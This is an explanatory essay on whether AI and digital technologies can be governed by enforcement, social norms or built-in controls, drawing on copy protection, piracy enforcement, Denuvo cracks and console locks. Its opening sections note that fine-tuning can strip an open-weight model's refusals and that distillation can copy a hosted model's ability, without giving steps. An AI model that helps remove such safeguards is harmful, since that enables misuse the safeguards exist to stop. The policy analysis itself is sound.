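# Whether AI and digital technologies can be regulated by enforcement rather than social norms

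## What enforcement, social norms and built-in controls are, and how to judge them

Governments and companies can control what people do with software, devices, networks and artificial intelligence (AI) in three main ways. Enforcement means detecting violations of a rule and punishing or stopping them. States can do this, and so can companies that control access, such as an app store that closes an account. A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct, which people follow because others follow it and disapprove of those who do not. A built-in control, such as copy protection on a film disc, is a limit in the software or hardware that prevents an act instead of punishing it afterwards. Most real arrangements combine these. For example, a law may require manufacturers to install a built-in control and punish people who get past it, but its success also depends on most owners never thinking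 of trying.

Disputes over such rules for AI are often about the people the rules fail to stop. Suppose a law requires every developer who publishes an AI model to train it to refuse requests for help with building a weapon. Someone with the model's files, some skill and a rented computer may be able to retrain it to comply. Critics conclude that the law is useless because it burdens honest users without stopping dangerous ones. Defenders answer that determined people can get around nearly all rules and safeguards, including speed limits, tax laws and door locks, and few would abolish them for that reason. Each side is right about some harms, because a rule that stops most people does a lot to prevent a harm that many people cause together but much less to prevent one that a single person can cause alone.

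The example depends on how developers distribute AI models. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up a model and are enough to run it. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can monitor requests, refuse them and block users. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data, and it can change the model's behaviour, including its refusals. Distillation is training one model on the answers of a stronger one, and it can give people some of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights.

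### Lessig's four regulators and the case of software

People debated whether digital technology could be regulated before these models existed. In the 1990s many writers held that no government could control behaviour on the internet, because users were anonymous and the network crossed every border. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) replied that these obstacles came from the network's design at the time, and that it could be designed differently. The paper distinguished four constraints on behaviour. Law threatens punishment after the act. Social norms do too, but a community imposes the punishment without central direction. Markets constrain through price. Architecture, meaning the physical world and whatever people have built in it, constrains people as they act, as when a wall stops a person from seeing into the next room. Code constrains people in the same way on a computer, for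 example through a screen that admits only users with a password.

Law can act directly or through the other three. In Lessig's example, a government can ban smoking, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that make smoking less acceptable, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. The last option changes the product and leaves the smoker's legal duties alone. Lessig thought its digital counterpart, regulating the people who write code, would be the most effective way to govern behaviour online. He proposed a browser setting that would tell websites a user was a child. At the time, two companies produced 90% of browsers, so a legislature would have had very few firms to supervise. Browsers were therefore a chokepoint, a place that many users must pass through and few parties run.

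In *Climbing the Walls of Your Electronic Cage*, a review of Lessig's book on the subject, Hetcher (2000) argued that Lessig had conceded too much to his opponents, because ordinary law could already reach the early internet through the companies that connected people to it. Hetcher's example was the American copyright statute of 1998, which set the conditions for internet providers to escape liability and required no new technology for identifying users.

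Code can regulate behaviour without binding everyone. In *The Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1998) accepted that hackers might choose whether to obey it, but added that "hackers are special" and that other people live under the code as they find it. He also saw that the argument is weaker for open code, because users who can read and change a program can remove whatever the government required. A world of mostly open software would therefore be harder to regulate. Lessig favoured open code partly for that reason, as a check on concentrated power. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, since whoever holds the weights can alter them.

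In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) agreed that code regulates but disputed the comparison with buildings. Software resembles a wall in being automated, so it works without a guard, and immediate, so it prevents an act that a court could only punish afterwards. But software is also plastic, meaning that a programmer can impose any rule she can state precisely. For example, she could write a virtual drinks machine that serves only customers who have never shaken another drinks machine, whereas no architect could build a physical one.

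From these properties Grimmelmann derived four traits:

- Software applies rules and leaves no room for discretion. A judge can hear a plea about special circumstances, while a program responds only to the facts its author thought to include.
- Its rules may be opaque. A user sees that an action fails, and often cannot find out why or who decided that it should.
- People cannot ignore it. Neighbours can settle a quarrel without caring what the law says, but Microsoft's activation system tied a copy of Office XP to one computer whatever the owner and a friend might have agreed.
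- It is prone to sudden failure. An attacker can test a possible weakness in milliseconds, whereas it takes years to learn whether a legal loophole holds, and no judge or police officer stands by to notice that something has gone wrong.

Sudden failure matters most when a rule applies to determined users, people willing to spend unusual amounts of time or money, or take unusual legal risks, to get past a control. Grimmelmann noted that they can often rebuild a program without the restriction they dislike, as hackers did with copy-protected floppy disks in the 1980s. If they can also share the result, one person who gets past the control lets everyone else do so too, a property known as "break once, run everywhere".

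Princeton CITP's *Regulation by Software*, a blog post on Grimmelmann's paper, relays the sceptics' objection that if every designed object regulates, including toothpicks and squeaky tennis shoes, then saying that software regulates tells us little. The objection has some force against the slogan "code is law", but less against the four traits, because toothpicks do not share them and they give specific reasons to expect a built-in control to succeed in one setting and fail in another.

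### Punishment and the chance of being caught

The economic theory of enforcement begins with the assumption, made by Becker (1974) in *Crime and Punishment*, that a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Raising either the probability of conviction or the punishment makes an offence less attractive. The theory alone does not determine which works better, because that depends on the person's attitude to risk. Someone indifferent to risk is deterred equally by a 1% chance of losing 10,000 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. Someone who likes risk responds more to a change in the probability, and someone who dislikes it responds more to a change in the punishment.

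Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely, because catching people costs money. Rules about digital conduct tend to follow this pattern, because detection is expensive and a legislature can write a large penalty into a statute at no cost. Becker also noted that the policy can backfire, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty seems too harsh.

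The evidence on crime weighs against relying on harsh penalties. *Deterrence*, a research review by the criminologist Nagin, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people and that the severity of the punishment matters much less. Young people in Florida face markedly heavier penalties from the day they turn 18, but a careful study of individual crime histories found no detectable drop in offending at that age. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence, did reduce arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit. Increasing police presence has reduced crime more consistently. When terrorism alerts raised the number of officers around the Mall in Washington by an estimated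 50%, crime there fell. In a randomised trial that doubled patrols at high-crime spots, calls to the police about crime dropped by 6% to 13%.

The certainty of being caught still deters people only if something unpleasant follows. In another randomised trial that Nagin described, people with unpaid court fines became much more likely to pay when they faced imminent jail time, even a short stay. Tyler (2024), a psychologist who studies why people obey the law, ranked the likelihood of punishment as most important, then its speed, then its severity. Nagin was less sure about speed, which is hard to measure and has no clear effect even in theory, since some people would rather get a punishment over with.

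Nearly all of this research concerns street crime, so it needs care when applied to software. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud changed less. Most digital violations resemble fraud more than robbery, in that a visible police officer makes no difference to them. The perceived chance of detection probably still matters, whether it comes from a patrol, a payment record or a provider that monitors its accounts. Nagin warns that arrests per reported crime cannot measure deterrence, because they leave out every offence that someone considered and gave up. The same problem applies to digital rules, so a rule with few prosecutions may be working well or hardly at all.

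Research on high-crime places is also relevant to chokepoints. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police, so a small force in the right places could cover much of the problem. Studies of policing focused on such places found no material shift of crime to neighbouring streets. That finding is a less reliable guide online, where a user may be able to change suppliers in minutes.

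### How norms work, and how law changes them

Levin wrote in a law-journal note on code and norms that legal scholars generally use "social norms" to mean informal rules that people follow from an internalised sense of duty, fear of sanctions outside the law, or both. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) is stricter. A norm exists in a group, on her account, if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it provided that they expect most others to follow it and believe most others think they ought to. These conditions explain why norms can collapse quickly. If people refrain from copying films because they think nobody else does it, they lose that reason when they learn that copying is universal.

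Norms also depend on other people noticing what someone does. Lessig thought they might be the best regulator in a small, closely knit community, with law or markets taking over as the ties loosen. Grimmelmann similarly pointed out that people can't disapprove of conduct they don't know about. An engineer at an AI company has colleagues who will notice a broken rule, while someone using a downloaded model alone at home is restrained only by conscience.

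Law affects what people regard as acceptable, so enforcement and norms are not strict alternatives. Cass Sunstein, in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), pointed to rules against littering, which the authorities seldom enforce but which still signal how people should behave. Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), proposed that a new law influences behavior by showing people what others approve of and giving them a common point around which to coordinate. A ban on some use of AI could therefore change conduct before anyone brings a case, but it might not if the public regards the ban as foolish or sees everyone ignoring it.

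Whether people obey a rule depends a lot on what they think of the authority behind it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler reported interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported obeying the law more, and this view predicted their compliance better than their fear of punishment did. The study relied on self-reports and covered mostly minor offences, so it is better evidence about ordinary users than about the few who would go to great lengths to break a rule.

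### The compliance condition

Becker's calculation can take in built-in controls and norms by adding a term for each. A person complies with a rule if

b < c + pF + n

where b is the benefit of breaking the rule, c the cost of circumvention, p the chance of punishment, F the size of the punishment and n the cost of breaking a norm, all in the same units. Take c = 50, p = 0.01, F = 10,000 and n = 30. The expected punishment pF is 100, and the threshold is 50 + 100 + 30 = 180. Someone who would gain 100 from breaking the rule complies. Someone who would gain 500 does not.

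Each of the three terms can shrink for a different reason. If a skilled person publishes a tool that reduces the cost of circumvention from 50 to 2, the threshold falls from 180 to 132 for everyone who can find the tool. If the user lives in a country where no authority will act, pF disappears and the threshold falls from 180 to 80. A user in such a country who has the tool and whose friends see nothing wrong in using it faces a threshold of 2, and will break the rule for almost any benefit.

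The condition also helps to explain Nagin's result. He suggested that certainty matters so much partly because arrest brings disgrace and lost standing, whatever sentence follows. If so, part of n depends on p. Suppose that 10 of the 30 is guilt, felt even if nobody finds out, and the other 20 is a 1% chance of losing standing worth 2,000. Doubling the punishment raises the threshold from 180 to 280. Doubling the chance of being caught raises it to 300, because it also doubles the expected loss of standing.

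A 1% chance of being caught may be too small to deter anybody. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work for policymakers, called the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Paternoster and Iovanni discussed a hypothesis that would explain this, that severity deters only when certainty is high enough to make the threat credible. If people treat 1% as zero, the threshold in the example is 60, the sum of the cost of circumvention and the guilt, and increasing F will not change it. The formula is also a simplification, because it assumes that people are indifferent to risk and weigh up each act, when many never consider breaking the rule.

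### What counts as effective

People gain different amounts from breaking a rule, so a threshold of 180 stops only those who stand to gain less than that. If 900 of 1,000 would-be violators fall below it, the rule stops 90% of them. Whether that is a good result depends on how much harm the other 100 can do.

For many harms, stopping most violations is enough. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit, and his answer was usually more than zero. He added together the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them, and looked for the policy that minimises the total. The Encyclopedia of Law and Economics summarises his argument by saying that there is an optimal amount of crime, because fighting crime is costly too. If 1,000 violations each do harm worth 50, stopping 90% of them reduces the total harm from 50,000 to 5,000.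 A censor may likewise be satisfied if delay and inconvenience keep most readers away from a banned site, even though a minority still gets through.

A built-in control also inconveniences people who would never have broken the rule, a cost Becker did not count. If the control in this example costs each of 100,000 legitimate users 0.10 in lost time, the total is 10,000, well below the 45,000 of harm it prevents. With a million legitimate users, the total is 100,000 and the control does more harm than good. Designers can easily miss this cost because, as Grimmelmann observed, a programmer can see that a rule is operating but not how people feel about it, whereas markets respond to those feelings through prices and judges by making exceptions.

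The arithmetic changes when one success is a disaster, as it would be if a single person used a model to help release a dangerous pathogen. What matters then is the chance that at least one person succeeds. If N people each have a probability q of both trying and succeeding, that chance is

1 - (1 - q)^N

With a million people and q equal to one in 100,000, the expected number of successful attempts, Nq, is 10, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. A control that stops 90% of them reduces the expected number to 1 but leaves a 63% chance of disaster. It therefore cuts this risk by little more than a third, although it would cut an accumulating harm by nine tenths. Stopping 99% leaves a risk of about 10%, and stopping 99.9% leaves about 1%.

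The formula assumes that each person's success is independent of everyone else's, which is often untrue of real controls. A control might have a 90% chance of stopping everybody and a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets everybody through. It would also prevent 90% of successes on average, but the chance of disaster would be about 10% instead of 63%, with many successes at once if the flaw exists. Two controls with the same average can therefore carry very different risks, depending on whether they fail for one person at a time or for everyone together.

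The percentage of people a control stops may also overstate the protection it gives, because those people are not a random sample. Suppose that 900 casual users account for one of the ten expected successes and 100 skilled users account for the other nine. A control that defeats every casual user and no skilled one stops 90% of the people but prevents only 10% of the expected successes. The chance of at least one disaster stays above 99.9%. This is the critics' strongest argument against rules that stop only some people, and it depends on who the attackers are and how much skill they need.

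A control that will eventually fail can still be worth having if someone uses the delay to prepare, for example by developing a vaccine or repairing the software that an attacker would exploit. If successful attempts would otherwise arrive at a steady rate of ten a year, the first would come after about five weeks on average. A control that stops 90% of them extends the average wait to a year, and one that stops 99% extends it to ten years.

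## Copy protection for films, music and games

Copy protection, which the industry calls digital rights management (DRM), is a built-in control that limits what buyers can do with a film, song or program once they have it. Most systems rely on encryption. The publisher scrambles the work, and the customer's player or computer holds a key that unscrambles it. Encryption is very good at keeping a message from outsiders when the sender trusts the recipient, but a film publisher does not trust its customers. The customer's player has to contain the scrambled film, the key and the instructions for using it, because otherwise the customer could not watch the film. Designers can hide the key and make the instructions hard to follow, but they cannot leave either out. Even if nobody finds the key, a camera can record the film from the screen.

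### The darknet argument

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers considered how much this weakness matters once customers can send files to each other. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the networks and technologies through which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

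- Some users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link users to each other.

The first assumption holds even if only one person can break the protection or gets hold of a copy before the publisher has locked it. Everyone else can then download the unlocked copy, so the result is "break once, run everywhere". Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post on the paper, called this "break once, infringe anywhere" and concluded that copy protection has to be perfect where file sharing is widespread.

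Engineers used the phrase "break-once, break everywhere" for a weak system, in which what someone learns by breaking one player lets other people break theirs. They called a system strong if that knowledge is useless on any other player. This kind of strength slows the spread of tools for breaking players, but it does much less to protect a film or song, because a single unlocked copy plays on any machine.

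How well copy protection works also depends on the network through which copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argued that even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies immediately reached everyone interested, but that even a weak system would be highly effective if people shared only within small, isolated groups. They considered legal action the most powerful threat to file sharing, because users need a way to find files and the early networks kept their index in one place. Napster, which made music sharing popular in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but ran the index itself. Courts ordered it to refuse certain searches and then to police the whole network, and users left as the library shrank. Gnutella, a later network, had no central index to attack, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and anyone could trace those users. Biddle and colleagues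 expected that if lawsuits closed the public networks, sharing would move into groups of friends, where outsiders could hardly observe it.

The argument covers works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers. The engineers excluded military and industrial secrets, so the argument fits published model weights better than weights a company keeps on its own computers. They also thought goods sold to corporations were safer from copying, because most corporations try to stay within the law and police their own networks.

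### DVDs and the law against circumvention

The Content Scramble System protected films on DVD by encrypting them, and only manufacturers who signed a licence received the keys needed to build a player. The licence gave the film industry a say in how players worked. For example, manufacturers had to respect region codes, which stopped a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. Player manufacturers were thus a chokepoint, like the browser companies in Lessig's proposal, but a private contract bound them instead of a statute.

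In October 1999 a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that removed the scrambling on DVDs. The code spread around the world on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts, although American law made it a crime to develop such programs. The industry could not recall the discs and players that people already owned. Biddle and colleagues considered DVD scrambling the model case of a weak system.

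That law was section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, the same statute that Hetcher had cited for its rules on internet providers. Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately forbids making or distributing tools for doing so. The ban on tools matters more in practice, because it targets the few people with the skill to make them, and everyone else depends on those tools.

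Film studios won the first court cases in the United States, but people could still find DeCSS on the internet. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal judge in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting the program or linking to copies elsewhere, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

Section 1201 had more effect on businesses. American courts stopped 321 Studios from selling a DVD-copying program in 2004. In 2009 they stopped RealNetworks from selling one whose copies stayed locked to the buyer's own computers. Customers willing to search could still get a free tool, but they could not buy one from an established company. The law therefore prevented copying by people who would have done it only with a program bought from a shop, including some copying that many people would consider harmless.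 Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, for instance to teachers who need film clips, but these permit only the act of circumvention, and selling the tools remains banned.

DVD sales exceeded what Biddle and colleagues called the industry's "wildest expectations", even though the discs' copy protection had been broken. Film files were large and connections slow, so in 2002 only very determined or very price-sensitive users would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. The studios could tolerate the broken protection while copying remained inconvenient.

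### Suing users and blocking sites

Most music CDs had no copy protection at all, so the record companies had to rely on enforcement. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after Napster appeared, according to *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), and most studies attribute a significant part of such losses to piracy. In September 2003 the American record industry began suing individual file sharers. By the time it announced an end to the campaign in December 2008, it had taken action against about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

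This was close to the policy that Becker had found cheapest, in which very few people are caught but each is punished severely. Tens of millions of Americans were sharing files, so any one person's chance of being sued was far below 1%. Sharing still fell at first. In Pew Research Center surveys, the proportion of American internet users who said they downloaded music dropped from 29% in the spring of 2003 to 14% at the end of the year. Part of that drop may have occurred because people were less willing to admit to downloading once the suits were in the news, and by February 2004 the figure was back up to 18%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2006) tracked more than 2,000 file sharers and found that the legal threats reduced sharing, but that a substantial amount of music remained available on the networks.

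France tried milder penalties and a much higher chance of detection. Under a 2009 law, the agency Hadopi sent warnings to internet subscribers when copyright owners detected file sharing on their connections. After a third offence, a judge could impose a fine and, until 2013, temporarily cut off the subscriber's internet access. A study of iTunes sales by Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen (2014) found that French song sales rose by about 22% and album sales by 25%, compared with a group of other European countries. The increase began in the spring of 2009, while politicians were still debating the law and well before the agency sent its first warning. That timing fits McAdams's idea that a law can change conduct by showing people what others approve of, but it also fits fear of an expected penalty. A survey of French internet users by Arnold and colleagues (2014) found no deterrent effect,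 and some evidence that people with file sharers among their friends had moved to channels the agency did not monitor. By 2020 Hadopi had cost about €82 million and had led to about €87,000 in fines, though fines are a poor measure of its success for the reason Nagin gave about arrests.

Danaher and colleagues reported that most studies of action against consumers find that it works, although one found no effect on cinema takings. Such action is expensive and the public dislikes it, so governments have turned to the sites that supply pirated works. Internet providers can block a site for all their customers without identifying anyone, and by 2016 more than 25 countries had tried this. Users can get around a block by going to another site, finding a copy of the blocked one at a new address, or subscribing to a VPN, which hides their traffic from local blocking by routing it through another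 place.

British courts ordered three rounds of blocking that let the researchers test how much these escape routes matter. In 2012 the six largest internet providers, with 98% of the market, blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in the country. They blocked 19 more video sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. Almost every household faced the blocks, so the researchers had no unaffected group and instead compared people by how heavily they had used the blocked sites beforehand. If blocking changed behaviour, it should have changed more among heavier users, who lost more.

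Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal sites. Its users went to other piracy sites and to VPN providers. The two larger rounds of blocking did reduce piracy, and affected users increased their use of paid streaming sites by 7% to 12%. The 2014 round also led to new paid subscriptions. The researchers think this is because most people know of a second piracy site, but few know of twenty. After a large round of blocking, a user has to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk malicious software, and some prefer to pay. Friction is the added cost, delay or trouble imposed by a control that people can get around. Here it had a measurable effect even though every pirated film was still online.

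Other cases fit the same explanation. When the authorities shut down Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, legal sales of blockbuster films rose. The shutdown of Kino.to, a German site that only linked to files stored elsewhere, achieved little because new linking sites replaced it. The researchers' funding is a reason for some caution. In an earlier version of the blocking paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclosed that their programme at Carnegie Mellon University receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America. Danaher has replied, in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that he is guaranteed the right to publish his results whatever the studios say about them. The same group also reported that the 2012 block failed, which a film-industry sponsor probably would not have wanted.

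### File-sharing norms and cheap legal streaming

All these measures made piracy harder or riskier. The best evidence on whether they also made people think it was wrong comes from Sweden. In April 2009 a new Swedish law made it easier for copyright owners to find out who was behind an internet address. The legal sociologists Måns Svensson and Stefan Larsson surveyed young Swedes before and after it took effect. Fewer said afterwards that they shared files, but social norms had hardly changed, and respondents still felt little pressure from friends, family or teachers to stop.

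Adermon and Liang (2014) measured how behaviour changed under the same law. Internet traffic fell and music sales rose, but most of the effect disappeared after about six months, which they attributed to weak enforcement. Together, the two studies suggest that the law raised the expected punishment without strengthening social norms against breaking it. Once people saw how few cases came to court, they had no other reason to keep complying.

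Cheap legal supply encourages compliance by reducing what a person gains from breaking the rule. Biddle and colleagues recommended it in 2002. They argued that stronger protection can drive buyers away, because a locked song is worth less to a customer than a free download, and advised sellers to compete on convenience and price. When the American television network NBC withdrew its programmes from iTunes in December 2007, piracy of those programmes rose by about 11% compared with other networks' shows. Spotify opened to the public in Sweden in October 2008, only months before the new law, and may have caused some of the change that researchers saw there. Aguiar and Waldfogel, who studied Spotify's effect on music sales, concluded that it displaced both piracy and paid downloads, leaving the industry's revenue about the same.

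Recorded-music revenue began to grow again in 2015, mainly because of streaming. Enforcement still had a role. Some British users gave up piracy after the 2013 and 2014 blocks, but the blocks would probably have achieved less if those users had had no legal services to turn to.

### Denuvo and the value of delay

Games are easier to protect than films or songs. A film is passive data, so its protection depends on keeping a key secret. A game is a program, so a publisher can build checks into code that has to run anyway. Biddle and colleagues considered software easier to protect because a program only needs to resist tampering, but they noted that every software protection in use up to then had been broken.

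Denuvo Anti-Tamper, made by an Austrian company that belongs to the security firm Irdeto, is the best-known protection for PC games. It protects a game's licence checks from alteration. Crackers, who remove or defeat such protection, have broken it in some games within days of release and in others only after months. Tom's Hardware noted that Denuvo was widely regarded as the benchmark for PC game protection until 2026.

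William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what the delay is worth. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that he studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the online games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he used the number of user reviews and players instead, as Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* explains. He compared games that had already been cracked with similar games that were still protected. This comparison works only if the timing of cracks is largely random. If crackers targeted the most popular games first, the cracked games would differ from the protected ones in other ways too. According to heise's report on the study, *Games*, crackers did not break expensive or well-reviewed games any faster than others, which supports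 the method.

A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks cost about 5%. A crack after twelve weeks cost close to nothing, because most games earn very little by then. Press summaries differ on the average loss. Heise reported a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks, while Slashdot reported an average of 19%.

These figures are roughly what one would get if the loss halved every three weeks:

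L(t) = 20% × (1/2)^(t/3)

where L is the share of revenue lost to a crack that appears t weeks after release. The formula gives 20% at release, 5% after six weeks and 1.25% after twelve. If it holds, a lock that survives for three weeks saves half as much revenue as one that nobody ever breaks, and a lock that survives for six weeks saves three quarters. For a game that would earn $10 million without piracy, a crack on the first day costs $2 million and a crack after six weeks costs $500,000. Six weeks of protection are therefore worth $1.5 million, less Denuvo's fee and any sales lost to customers who avoid protected games.

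Volckmann could not measure those lost sales because every game in his sample had Denuvo. Many players believe Denuvo slows their computers, though the evidence is disputed. He concluded that publishers could drop the protection after twelve weeks at almost no cost, and many already remove it after a few months. McNally (2026), in *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks*, noted that publishers also pay for Denuvo for as long as they keep it. Delaying piracy is worth this much only because a game earns most of its money in its first weeks. Protection that fails after six weeks would do far less for a film that a studio hopes to sell for decades.

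In 2026 the delay nearly disappeared. At the end of 2025 crackers had developed a new kind of bypass that leaves Denuvo in place but fools its checks. TechSpot reported that they got past the protection on major releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* within hours, and Tom's Hardware reported that by April pirated copies were normally available on the day of release. Irdeto promised a countermeasure. To use the bypass, players had to switch off some of Windows' security features. Those who refused had to wait for a conventional crack, which took about six weeks for *Resident Evil Requiem*, according to DSOGaming. By Volckmann's estimates, a delay that long saves most of the revenue at stake from these players, but nobody knows how many there were.

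Conventional cracks then sped up as well. Most came from one anonymous cracker, voices38, who released five in about 24 hours in early September, and another person broke a sixth game, according to Notebookcheck. On 14 September Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Denuvo owns none of them, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. It relied instead on the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules, which allow anyone harmed by a violation to sue, as Van der Sar explained in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported that the company also asked for an order covering future games. voices38 responded publicly, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

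Denuvo had succeeded before against a cracker it could find. In 2018 it gave the results of its own investigation to the Bulgarian police, who seized the equipment of a man known as Voksi, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Denuvo investigation reportedly leads to arrest for games pirate Voksi*. When Denuvo sued the cracker voices38, it did not know who that was. In October the court let it demand account records from three companies. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*, Discord had no name, email address or IP address on file, and Reddit refused to hand over anything. Valve, which runs Steam, produced records for seven accounts with different billing names and data pointing to at least five countries. In November Denuvo asked the court for another 90 days, while voices38 was still releasing cracks.

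The suit also seems to have frightened DenuvOwO. The group, which had released bypasses for more than 60 games, disbanded within two weeks of the filing, according to Sobiraj (2026) in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. His account relies on forum and X posts, including a message attributed to a member of the group. One forum user suspected that every bypass the group had released contained the source code, which would let others continue the work fairly easily.

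## Locked game consoles and phones

Denuvo has to protect games on computers that Denuvo's developer neither built nor controls. Companies that sell consoles and phones have more control because they design the device, write its system software and usually run its store and online service. They use this control to stop owners from running unapproved software. Bypassing these limits is called jailbreaking.

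Console makers lock their machines mainly for money. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's summary of a Microsoft talk, explains that modern consoles sell for less than they cost to make and that the company earns its profit on games. A console that plays pirated games may never pay for itself. Apple says it locks the iPhone mainly for security, though it also earns commission on App Store sales.

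### How the lock works

The lock starts with a short program that the manufacturer writes permanently into the main chip. It runs first whenever someone switches the device on, and neither the owner nor the manufacturer can change it afterwards. Engineers call it the root of trust, because every later check depends on it. Start-up then goes through these steps:

1. The permanent program reads the next piece of software from storage and checks its digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for that exact software.
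2. If the signature is valid, that software runs and checks the operating system in the same way.
3. The operating system checks each game or app before running it.
4. If any check fails, the device refuses to continue.

The manufacturer keeps the signing key to itself. The device holds only a matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot produce one. This is a real advantage over DVD protection, because someone who reads every signature-checking key in a phone still cannot sign a program. An attacker has to find a mistake in approved software or make the chip itself misbehave. (Consoles encrypt their games too, so they do contain some secrets, and the chip has to hide them.)

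Approved software contains many mistakes, but the manufacturer can correct them with updates, and a one-way counter in the chip can stop the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. Only a flaw in the root of trust is permanent, because the company cannot rewrite that program in devices it has already sold. The online service can also refuse a console whose software is altered or out of date. Limits built into AI chips would need a similar root of trust.

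### The first Xbox and the Xbox One

Microsoft released its first Xbox in November 2001, and hackers had broken its start-up protection by the middle of 2002. In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Steil (2005), a member of a group that wanted to run the free operating system Linux on the console, blamed much of the failure on cost-cutting. Microsoft had used a standard Intel processor, so it had to put the secret start-up code in a neighbouring chip. The key travelled between the two over a connection that Microsoft's engineers believed nobody could read. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, built equipment that read it. Other people then found that the code did not check the next stage of start-up, because the designers had switched to an encryption method that could not perform the check.

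Microsoft scrapped thousands of chips to introduce a corrected version, but that version was also flawed, and the company decided not to pay for a third. When hackers exploited a mistake in the console's menu program, Microsoft blocked that program. The hackers then switched to a second program with the same mistake, and then to a third, which Microsoft could not block without breaking games that customers had already bought.

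Steil also criticised Microsoft for using one lock against three groups with different aims. Linux users wanted a cheap computer, hobbyists wanted to run their own programs, and pirates wanted free games. Since the same lock stopped all of them, each group benefited from the others' work on breaking it. Sony officially supported Linux on the rival PlayStation 2, which took longer to break. "When you are fair, people don't fight you," Steil wrote. The comparison is at best weak evidence for this, because, as he acknowledged, the Xbox may have had the weaker design.

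Microsoft and the chip company AMD designed a custom processor for the Xbox One, which was released on 22 November 2013. Tony Chen, who led the work on its security, assumed that the owner was the attacker and could read or alter everything outside the processor, including the memory. According to 3mdeb, each cryptographic key was available only during the stage of start-up that needed it, and restarting the console returned it to a known state. Chen's team also aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

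Steil would have disliked that target. He thought that a security system either works or does not, and that obstacles hardly slow hackers down because some of them have excellent skills and equipment. He was right about the people who find the first way in. What everyone else pays depends on how easily they can reuse the discovery. If research costing R serves M owners, and each machine then needs parts and labour costing m, the cost per owner is

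R/M + m

If the research costs $1 million and 100,000 owners use it, each owner's share is $10. Adding a $40 chip brings the cost of the attack to $50 per console, far below Chen's $600. But if every console needs $1,000 of skilled work, the attack costs more than the games, however many people share the research. Microsoft had been thinking this way since the Xbox 360. One of its staff told bit-tech that somebody would eventually get around the security, but that the method need not work on anyone else's machine.

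Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, said that hackers had modified every earlier console to allow piracy, but that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both lasted nearly six years. This overstated the PlayStation 4's record, since Kotaku noted that people considered it jailbroken by 2016. The Xbox One lasted more than twelve years. A researcher published a flaw in part of its system software in 2024, but that flaw did not give access to its games. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, explains that such a flaw was of little use because breaking one version of the software did not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones, and all the software except the permanent start-up program could be replaced.

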